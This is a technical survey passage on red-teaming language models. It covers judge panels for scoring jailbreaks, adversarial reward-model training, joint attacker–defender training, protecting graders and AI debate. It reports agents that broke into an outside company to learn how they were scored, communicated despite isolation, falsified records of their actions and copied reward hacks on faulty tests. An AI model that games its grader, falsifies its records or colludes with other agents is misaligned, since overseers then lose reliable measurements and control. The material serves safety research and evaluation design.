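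A panel of models reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using the open-source toolkit HackAgent, and judged the results in two stages. During the attack, a single model scored each reply, and its scores guided the search. Afterwards, five judge models from five companies re-examined every reply that the first stage had flagged. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of the five judged it harmful. The panel confirmed 3,217 of the 6,840 flagged replies, or 47%.

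The share that survived ranged from 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the attack and the target. Against Opus 4.8, 55.2% survived when the attacker reworded each request once, and 15.5% when it kept rewriting the request in eight parallel streams until the scorer flagged a reply. This gap is consistent with longer searches finding more of the scorer's mistakes, but the amount of search can't be the whole explanation, because 54.4% survived when the attacker used a tree-shaped search, which also follows the scorer. The 93.8% is hard to compare with the rest because the attacking model in that campaign did its own first-stage scoring.

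Panels also need checking for members that are much stricter or laxer than the others. Four of Franco's judges confirmed between 58% and 67% of the flagged replies, but the fifth confirmed only 20%, so the four-of-five rule usually required all four others to agree. In an earlier panel of three, one judge had confirmed nearly everything, so one other vote in effect decided the result. The threshold can even change which model looks more robust. Opus 4.8 does better than Fable 5.1 if at least three judges must agree, but worse if one or two are enough.

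Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. At least three of the four judges fell from just over 50% accuracy to 30% or less on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. A panel in the second stage also can't recover real successes that the first stage missed, because it never sees them.

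Human review is the standard for all these methods, but reviewers disagree, as those in Ganguli and colleagues' study did, and they can read only a small part of a large campaign. They also need to read whole replies. Franco read a sample of successes that the panel had confirmed unanimously. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A hurried reviewer would have marked them as safe. Franco did not have people audit the results at scale, so the 47% measures agreement with a panel rather than with human reviewers.

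A sensible judge for the email assistant combines a program that reads the mail log, a rubric for harms the log doesn't record, and people who check samples of the results from both.

### Scoring the request and the response separately

A verdict on the assistant combines two judgements. One is whether it should have done what the text asked, and the other is what it did. Keeping them apart gives four outcomes:

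| | Assistant carries it out | Assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request from the user | Pass | Fail |
| Instruction planted by the attacker | Fail | Pass, if the user's own task still gets done |

The designer should label the request before the attacker rewrites it. Otherwise, a disguise that fools the defender may also fool the judge into calling the request legitimate. The StrongREJECT template avoids this by showing the judge the original forbidden request and the reply, without the attacker's wording. The label holds only if the rewritten version still asks for the same thing, so the designer also needs a relevance check like the one described earlier. The judge of the response then only has to decide whether the assistant complied, refused or did something else.

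The judge, like the payoffs, must count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, or the defender can pass by doing nothing. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that an injection detector screening what GPT-4o reads in AgentDojo cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 83.0% to 41.5%. AgentDojo therefore also reports "utility under attack", the share of cases in which the agent finishes the user's task correctly and the attack has no side effects.

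Franco's campaign shows how refusals can complicate a comparison. Tree search succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. But across the attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5 replied to only 56% of prompts, and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among the tree-search prompts that each model answered, the success rates were almost the same, 10.1% and 9.7%. All the requests were harmful, so declining was the right response. But the test included no legitimate requests, so we can't tell whether Fable 5 is better at recognising harm or simply answers less.

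### Training the judge on attacks

A reward model is a judge that developers train, so they can also train it adversarially. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking model to write bad replies that a target reward model scores highly. Since bad replies are hard to identify automatically, they used a second reward model as a reference. If the target's score $R_1$ is above a threshold set by ordinary replies to the same prompt, the attacker earns

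$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

where $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is around 10. Suppose both scores average zero on ordinary replies, and the target gives some reply a 2. If the second model gives it −1, the attacker earns 12. If the second model also gives it a 2, the attacker earns −18.

The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human annotators, who did not know which method had produced each reply, confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks. On one reward model, they confirmed 83% while a large language model acting as judge confirmed only 24%, so an evaluation using that judge alone would have missed most of the attacks that humans confirmed.

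Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 training pairs that ranked an ordinary reply above an adversarial one, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Chatbots trained with the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike.

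The attack stopped working, but this is limited evidence of robustness. The −18 in the example steers the attacker away from any reply that fools both reward models, so the method can't find the mistakes they share, a limit Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Protection also may not carry over to new attacks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models and search-ranking models against misspellings, word swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the models' internal representation of words. Training against one of these often left a model weak against others. Combining several methods gave broader protection, and reward models trained this way led to less reward hacking.

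*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) initially leaves the reward model unchanged. One model, the Hacker, searches for the reward model's flaws, while another, the Auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it wasn't rewarded for this, and an Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. This suggests that exploits share features that a detector can learn, even where robustness to one attack doesn't protect against the next.

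### Protecting the grader

An attacker can also target the system around the judge, including its scores, its code and the records it reads. *ADVERSA* (2026) never shows the judges' scores to the attacker, so the attacker can't adapt to them. Hiding scores is easy in an evaluation, but an attacker in training has to learn from some verdict, so the developer should report results from a judge that had no part in the training. The judge should also see as little of the attacker's text as possible, since that text may contain instructions aimed at the judge. For the email assistant, the outgoing mail log is often enough.

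AI agents may attack outside systems to learn how they are graded. In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemingly more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal the answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible.

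The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The figure is approximate because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The incident is a reason to keep the grader and its records on systems the agents being tested can't reach, and to record actions from outside those agents' environment. It is also a reason to remove impossible tasks, since agents can score on them only by cheating.

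When agents can see one another's results, a single wrong verdict can lead others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

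Correcting the verdict helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Vaid suggests that the accepted label acts as permission and that the record also supplies a working method. The second reason would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

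Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. Still, if red-teaming agents share a record of past attacks, it seems wise to delete any that exploited the judge rather than relabel them as failures, since agents could still see how a relabelled attack worked.

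### Auditing the judge

The following procedure puts these findings to use. It assumes that the developer saves every reply, whether or not the judge flags it.

1. **Check the success conditions.** Before the campaign starts, confirm for each test that the condition is observable, that it isn't already true, and that both the user's task and the attacker's goal are achievable.
2. **Sample by attack type.** For each type of attack, draw flagged and unflagged replies at random. Random draws will rarely turn up a missed success. In the example with 10,000 attempts, the judge misses one success among about 9,800 unflagged attempts, and a sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including it. Add known successes to the judge's queue to measure how many it catches.
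3. **Collect blind human labels.** Show the labellers the original request and the whole reply, but not the judge's verdict, the attack method or the name of the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a workable model. Its hired labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples, and the researchers then reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed on harmful or harmless in 95% of them. Have two people label some of the replies independently, to see how much agreement is possible.
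4. **Calculate error rates for each attack type.** An overall average can hide an attack that succeeds mainly by fooling the judge. With 100 labelled flags and a true precision of 40%, the estimate will usually be within ten percentage points.
5. **Correct the reported figure.** Multiply the number of reported successes by the precision, then divide by the share of successes that the judge catches. In the example, 209 × 0.043 / 0.9 gives the true figure of 10. If the correction is large, repair the judge and rescore the saved replies before using its verdicts for training.
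6. **Repeat as the attacker improves.** Draw a fresh sample after every round of attacker training, and whenever the attack type, the defender or the judge changes. Do it at once if the reported success rate jumps. Keep the old labelled replies as well, to check that repairs to the judge haven't brought back earlier mistakes.

The audit has to be repeated even if the judge's error rates stay the same, because precision also depends on how often attacks on the defender succeed. If training makes the assistant ten times as robust, so that only 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the judge's precision in the example falls from 4% to less than 0.5%.

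## Training the attacker and the defender together

With the payoffs and the judge in place, training is a short loop that repeats a few hundred times. In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, one round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a harmful or benign starting request from a pool of 26,000.
2. The attacker reasons in private and then rewrites the request, to disguise a harmful one or make a benign one look suspicious.
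3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private before it answers.
4. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. These labels fix both sides' rewards.
5. An update makes the words of each output more likely if the output earned more than is usual for its role, and less likely if it earned less. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, so that it goes on writing readable text.

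For the email assistant, the attacker might try a fake notice from the IT department, a query from a fake supplier and a blunt command. If only the notice makes the assistant leak the invoices, the update makes the attacker more likely to write such notices and the assistant less likely to obey them. Each then trains against a slightly different opponent in the next round.

In the older practice, the developer trains an attacker against a frozen model, collects the attacks that work, retrains the model on them and starts again. Because the frozen model doesn't adapt during the attacker's training, the attacker tends to repeat itself. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way and had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 tactics, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic. When they trained the attacker and defender together, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The attacker trained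 against the frozen model was also supposed to preserve the intent of each request it rewrote, but only about 60% of its rewrites did.

Training a defender alone on a fixed set of attacks has the opposite problem. In the same experiments, such a defender soon became almost perfectly harmless on its training attacks. But on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way gave harmful replies 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the same model after self-play. (Qwen2.5 is a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.)

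These baselines freeze one side for the whole run, whereas a careful developer would attack and patch many times. Joint training can also work in turns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* presents AdvGRPO, which trains one side for ten steps while the other stays frozen, then swaps. Cutting the turns to a single step made little difference. Joint training and repeated patching therefore differ partly in how long each side stays frozen, and it isn't clear how long that can be before the defender gets worse.

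Paulus and colleagues tested how much a learning attacker adds. In one version of AdvGame, their attacker wrote new prompts throughout the run but learned only to keep to the right format, not to succeed. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender gave harmful replies to 69.6% of the WildJailbreak attacks. Training against this attacker cut the rate to 16.6%, and training against one that also learned to succeed cut it to 8.5%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the figures were 31.6%, 5.1% and 4.7%. Most of the benefit came from training on freshly written prompts with a suitable judge, but the attacker's improvement still roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak.

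### One shared model or two

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender, and an instruction sets which role the model plays. This method needs no more memory than ordinary safety training, but it takes 44–48% longer because the model also has to write the attacks. AdvGame uses two full models, and its runs used 16 high-end GPUs for up to 48 hours.

A model that plays both attacker and defender can learn from their opposite rewards only if the training update treats each role's rewards separately. Suppose the defender wins most rounds, typically earning 3 while the attacker earns −3. The average over both roles is then 0, so even the attacker's best attempts fall below it and even the defender's poor replies are above it. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each reward with the average for its own role, a step they found critical.

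Paulus and colleagues oppose any sharing of weights between the attacker and the defender. They expect the two roles' updates to interfere with each other, and warn that training may produce an attacker that refuses to attack. They also argue that being able to write harmful attacks on request makes a model unsafe as a defender. This last objection is strong if users can give the released model the attacker's instructions. With two models, the developer can release only the defender.

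La Malfa and colleagues put the interference into mathematics. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $y_A$ the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ the defender's reply and $r$ the defender's reward. The defender's objective $J_D$ is the expected value of $r$, and the attacker's is $J_A = -J_D$. The gradient of an expected reward is the expected product of the reward and the gradient of the log-probability of everything the model wrote. Both the prompt and the reply depend on $\theta$, so

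$$\nabla J_D = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_A) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A))\big], \qquad \nabla J_A = -\nabla J_D$$

Added together, these full gradients cancel, and a combined update would do nothing. The update that La Malfa and colleagues write down isn't zero, because it keeps only part of each gradient. The defender keeps the term for the reply and the attacker keeps the term for the prompt:

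$$g_D = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)\big], \qquad g_A = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big]$$

This matches real training, where each role learns only from the words it wrote. But the paper labels these partial gradients $\nabla J_D$ and $\nabla J_A$, as if they were the full ones, and keeps those labels when it next derives how a defender-only update affects the attacker. It finds that the attacker's objective changes by the step size $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients. With full gradients, that inner product would always be negative or zero, because one is the negative of the other.

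The argument can be repaired by keeping the terms apart. The full gradient of $J_A$ is $g_A - g_D$, so a small defender step $\eta g_D$ changes the attacker's objective by approximately

$$\eta\,\big(\langle g_A, g_D\rangle - \lVert g_D\rVert^2\big)$$

The term $-\lVert g_D\rVert^2$ comes from the defender improving, which lowers the attacker's score even when the two are separate models. Sharing weights adds the inner product $\langle g_A, g_D\rangle$, so training the defender also improves the attacker's writing if the product is positive and worsens it if negative. With $g_D = (1, 0)$, $g_A = (-0.5, 1)$ and a step of 0.1, the attacker's objective falls by 0.15, of which 0.10 comes from facing a better defender and 0.05 from the attacker's writing getting worse.

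The algebra doesn't determine whether sharing strengthens or weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues believe it weakens the attacker, and note that whenever the defender resists a prompt, the update makes the attacker less likely to write that prompt again. But a separate attacker also drops prompts that fail, so this alone doesn't count against sharing. With sharing, what the defender learns about disguised prompts could even help the attacker write them.

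Their own method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), removes the inner product by design. It freezes the base model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the adapter adds about 2% to the parameter count, and a full run took five hours on three GPUs. MAGIC goes further by training two separate agents over multi-turn conversations. Wen and colleagues, who developed it, report better defence than their baselines with no loss of helpfulness, and found that the attacker produced combinations of tactics it had not used before.

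### What the training runs found

Four of these methods have results on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so they can be roughly compared. The table gives scores before and after training. The attack columns show the share of prompts that led to a harmful reply. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The last column shows the share of suspicious-looking but benign WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

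| Method | Tested by | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 100% → 98.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% → 72.6% | 61.3% → 42.3% | 99.2% → 99.2% |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
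| ABS | La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% → 75.6% | 61.3% → 38.3% | 99.2% → 98.8% |
| AdvGRPO | *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |

The papers disagree about how much Self-RedTeam helps. It cut WildJailbreak failures by about two fifths in two tests and about a fifth in the third. On DAN, two teams found a clear improvement and one found none. The untrained model's scores also differ between papers, by up to 20 points on WildJailbreak and 25 on DAN, so the testing set-ups can't be equivalent. Paulus and colleagues, for instance, replaced the usual judge with GPT-4o and asked it whether responses were harmful, not whether the model refused. Only changes within a row mean much, and these still depend on the judge.

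AdvGRPO's apparent advantage over AdvGame on XSTest, a test for over-refusal, comes from differences in how the two were tested. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that AdvGRPO's defender answers 95.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest and AdvGame's answers 81.2%, but the second figure is copied from the AdvGame paper. The untrained model scored 95.6% in *Learning to Attack and Defend* and 82.4% in the AdvGame paper, so neither method changed the score much.

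AdvGame shows the largest improvement on attacks, and its defender also resisted many of the attacks that Paulus and colleagues ran directly against it. PAIR, an attack in which a model keeps rewording a request in response to the defender's replies, succeeded on 7.2% of requests against AdvGame, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 45.0% against the untrained model. AdvGame did not outperform Self-RedTeam against GCG, which searches for strings of unreadable text. GCG succeeded on 25.3% of requests against AdvGame, 23.4% against Self-RedTeam and 61.6% against the untrained model. AdvGame's attacker writes natural language, so its defender was not trained against such strings.

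AdvGame's Qwen defender kept its score of 71.8% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. It gained about six points on one test of chat quality and lost about two on another. The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were worse. AdvGame's version answered only 69.9% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%, so some of its safety came from refusing more often. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam, which answered 72.8%, while Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for theirs.

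Chat quality differed just as sharply. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, Paulus and colleagues' copy of Self-RedTeam dropped from 29.9% to 13.1%, whereas Liu and colleagues' Llama dropped only from 24.7% to 21.4%, possibly because Liu and colleagues mix 30,000 ordinary examples into training, with answers that the original model wrote. Without these examples, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, and with them it rose to 38.1%. However, the examples also made the model less safe, raising its failure rate on WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

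AdvGame and Self-RedTeam differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of sharing weights. ABS, which gives each role its own adapter, is a closer comparison to Self-RedTeam because La Malfa and colleagues adapted Self-RedTeam's code and kept its judge. With the smallest model, of 3 billion parameters, ABS did better on every attack test, and its average accuracy on reasoning tests stayed at 74% while Self-RedTeam's fell to 67%. At 7 billion the results were mixed. At 14 billion Self-RedTeam was safer on most tests, including WildJailbreak, where it failed on 66.1% of attacks and ABS failed on 70.6%. Perhaps larger models have enough capacity to keep the roles apart without separate adapters. But the two methods also differ in how much they train, because Self-RedTeam retrains all the weights and ABS trains only small adapters. Testing a single adapter shared by both roles would control for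 this difference.

The claim that ABS avoids over-refusal is less well supported. La Malfa and colleagues report XSTest compliance of 91.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version in one comparison but 88.4% in two others. The lower figure is slightly below Self-RedTeam's 88.8%.

They also ran a cross-play test, which pits an attacker from one training run against a defender from another. Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the defender gave substantial help:

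| Attacker | Defender | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive, but their figures are mostly evidence that the ABS attacker is stronger, since it also did better against the untrained model. Comparing the defenders would require testing both against the same attacker, and the only model that both attackers targeted was the untrained one. Part of the gap at 3 billion parameters also arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an actual attack.

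Small gaps can also come from random variation, so they should be interpreted cautiously. *Learning to Attack and Defend* repeated its experiments with three random seeds, using a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The full method's failure rate on WildJailbreak attacks averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Without a head start for the attacker, the average rose to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9 points, so comparing single runs could easily have reversed the ranking.

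Still, there is a good reason to give the attacker a head start. AdvGRPO makes several attempts at each request and rewards each one relative to the others. If an untrained attacker fails every time, the defender's attempts all score the same and the defender learns nothing. Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a good attacker. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on 14% of requests against GPT-4.1 in a single message, while a trained Qwen attacker succeeded on 79%.

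The two papers also report different results for the update rule. Paulus and colleagues found that GRPO, the rule behind AdvGRPO, was unstable in their game, and they got better results by learning from pairwise preferences. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, GRPO was stable in every variant, including those that left out one of the paper's additions. No single addition can therefore explain the stability, which may come from the judge or the use of adapters.

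### Why training can go in circles

Even with separate weights, two sides that each improve against the other need not make progress overall. The simplest example is the game

$$f(x, y) = xy$$

in which the defender picks $x$ to make $f$ small and the attacker picks $y$ to make it large. For the email assistant, a positive $y$ could mean that the attacker sends more fake IT notices than fake supplier queries, and a positive $x$ that the assistant guards more against supplier queries than against IT notices. The attacker gains when the assistant is guarding the wrong side. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where both treat the two kinds of message evenly.

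Now let both sides take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01 and rotates the pair around it by about 5.7 degrees. After about 63 steps, the pair has completed a full circle and is 37% further from the equilibrium than when it started. The attacker switches to IT notices, the assistant learns to block them and neglects supplier queries, and the attacker switches back. These swings grow even though each update is correct against the current opponent.

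If the two sides take turns, so that the attacker responds to the defender's new $x$ instead of its old one, the spiral stops growing, but play still circles without settling. Training a language model is far less regular than this game, but the same tendency to circle exists whenever each side's best move depends on what the other is doing now.

The oldest remedy is to average all the positions so far. Starting from $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with simultaneous steps, the players are 1.37 away from the equilibrium after 63 steps, or about one turn around it, but their average position is only 0.06 away because opposite sides of the circle cancel. In this example the average eventually drifts too, and after ten turns it is 0.35 away because the swings have grown so large. The average settles down if the steps shrink over time, or in games where the strategies are probabilities and can't grow without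 limit.

AdvGame uses a related method, generating training prompts and replies with models whose weights are a moving average of recent weights, so one odd update has less effect on what the other side sees. Of the changes that Paulus and colleagues tested, removing this average did the most harm, raising failures on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. They suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes. But averaging weights isn't the same as averaging strategies, and the experiment didn't measure cycles, so the benefit may come from smoother training in general.

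### Keeping old opponents

Cycles also depend on each side forgetting how to handle its opponent's earlier strategies. If the assistant still trains against last week's supplier queries while it learns to block IT notices, the attacker gains little by going back to them. Fictitious self-play extends this by training each side against the average of its opponent's past strategies. Policy-space response oracles, a more elaborate method, keeps a population on each side. It plays every attacker against every defender, calculates the equilibrium mixture of the existing players, trains a new player to do well against that mixture, and adds it to the population. The computation required grows quickly because each new player has to play every opponent on the other side.

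*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender and keeps a pool of past experience. The sampling rule favours cases where the defender did badly, but also returns to cases it has seldom tried. The defender therefore keeps practising on its worst failures without the need to store and run old attackers. Because stored prompts can't adapt, this method is better at keeping the defender from forgetting a known attack than at protecting it against variations on that attack. A population can also include different defenders, as it does when OpenAI trains GPT-Red.

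The clearest recent test of optimizing against past opponents comes from outside language-model safety. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War. In this game, short programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, the model proposed changes to existing programs, and the search looked for a new one that could beat earlier champions. The simulator determines which programs survive, so there is no judge to fool.

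Training against one fixed opponent produced specialists. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of 294 human-written opponents, but the average program beat or tied only 27.9%. Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 lineages over many rounds and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs that were not used in training. The average share that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds.

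Generality rose at every history length, including in runs where each new program faced only the previous champion, so a changing opponent seems to have been enough to raise it even without a growing history. Those runs still had some memory, because every round began its search from all earlier champions, whatever the history length. A longer history had a clearer effect on cycles, sets of three programs in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Moving from one past opponent to ten cut these by 77%.

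Kumar and colleagues also found that separate lineages came to behave more alike, which they interpreted as convergence towards one general strategy. The convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. A cautious developer of an email assistant would therefore keep old attackers in training to prevent relapses, but would not expect them to produce general robustness by themselves. If the developer samples evenly from a growing pool of attackers, each new one makes up a smaller share of training, so the assistant will adapt more slowly to a new attack.

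### Signs of trouble during a run

Reward curves are a poor guide to whether training is working, because both sides' rewards depend on the current opponent. A falling attack success rate can mean a better defender, a worse attacker or a passing phase of a cycle. A better check is to save both models at intervals and play every saved attacker against every saved defender. Suppose the success rates come out as follows:

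| | Defender at step 100 | Defender at step 200 | Defender at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at step 100 | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Attacker at step 200 | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| Attacker at step 300 | 20% | 45% | 20% |

The diagonal pairs each attacker with the defender it trained against, and there attack success falls from 30% to 25% to 20%. This apparent improvement hides losses on both sides. The oldest attacker beats the last defender more than half the time, so the defender has lost some of its early robustness. The last attacker does worse against the first defender than the first attacker did, so it has also lost some of its early skill. The obvious response is to put the old attackers back into training.

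An attacker may learn to exploit a quirk that only the defender it trains with has. Testing its attacks on untrained models and on defenders from other training runs will reveal this. AdvGame's attacker passed this test. With ten tries per request, it succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the untrained Qwen and 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's version, but only 11.3% against the defender it trained with. That low rate was therefore due to the defender's strength rather than the attacker's weakness.

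AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of framings, which may be why its defender did relatively badly on DAN, whose jailbreaks are very different in style. Whether attacks appear varied also depends on the measure. One attempted fix in *Learning to Attack and Defend* kept the attacker's word choice varied but left its main strategy unchanged. Similarity in meaning barely distinguished the ABS and Self-RedTeam attackers, even though their wording and length differed a great deal. It is safer to have a model or a person sort a sample of attacks by tactic, as Liu and colleagues did, and to track the share that use the most common tactic.

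The benign requests used to check for rising refusals should look suspicious, because a defender can refuse anything unusual while still answering plain requests. AdvGRPO trains its defender on plain benign requests, and the defender's helpfulness on held-out ones stayed high throughout training. Yet after training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker, it answered only 88.8% of the suspicious-looking benign requests in WildJailbreak, down from 99.2%. The worst case Liu and colleagues tested was a different safety-training method, LLM-LAT, which made Llama almost perfectly harmless but cut its XSTest compliance from 92.4% to 0.4%.

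If the defender keeps improving against its training partner but its cross-play scores against attackers from other runs stay flat, further training is probably just fitting the defender to that partner. The developer can then bring in different opponents or stop at an earlier checkpoint. Checkpoints are worth saving often, because a run can fail suddenly. One 7-billion-parameter ABS run looked healthy at step 50, with 90.4% compliance on XSTest. By step 100, compliance had fallen to 3.2% and the measured attack success rate on both WildJailbreak and DAN was 100%. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically produce strings of exclamation marks, so the 100% probably reflects how the scorer treats nonsense more than it reflects real harm.

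## Using a contest between AIs to check an answer

Unlike an attack on the email assistant, which leaves a trace in the mail log, a wrong answer may leave no trace. Suppose the user asks how many of the 1,024 messages in her archive complain about late deliveries. She can't check the assistant's number without reading them all, and a weaker model acting as judge may accept whatever number comes with the most confident explanation. One remedy is to train a second model to find mistakes in the answer. The two models then compete over whether the answer is right, before a judge weaker than either of them.

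### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two equally capable models, which can be copies of one model, on the following game:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
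5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Only training needs the debate. Afterwards, the model can simply give its answer.

In the archive example, one debater might answer 312 and the other 290. The debater that answered 312 then has to divide its total, for instance into 150 complaints in the older half of the archive and 162 in the newer half. If 312 is wrong, at least one of these numbers is wrong too. The opponent picks the wrong half, the claimant divides that half again, and after ten divisions they disagree about a single message, which the judge reads. The judge has checked ten additions and one message instead of 1,024 messages. (Irving and colleagues use the same procedure for counting prime numbers.)

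The debate can be this short because it follows only one line of argument, chosen by an opponent that gains from picking the weakest point. In a debate of two statements, the side defending an answer to question $q$ wins under perfect play if

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Here $x$ is the defender's statement, $y$ is the opponent's reply, and $H$ is the judge's verdict, where 1 means the judge accepts the answer. Longer debates add more alternating statements. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough of them, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of limited length. Without an opponent, the same judge could solve only problems in NP, whose answers come with evidence it can check directly.

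The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies $H$ without error. With human judges, debate depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium. But if the judge prefers some false answer no matter what the opponent replies, giving that answer is the best strategy, so both debaters will give it at equilibrium and their agreement would look like confirmation.

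In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues showed two debaters an image of a handwritten digit and let them reveal six pixels to a judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the debates, whereas the judge identified the digit only 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels without a debate. These figures aren't quite comparable. Judging a debate was easier in that the judge compared two digits instead of ten, but harder in that the liar could choose the most convincing of the nine wrong digits. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, which made lying harder than it would be in a debate conducted in words.

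### Flaws that neither side can find

In the archive example, the honest debater can find the false half by counting. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

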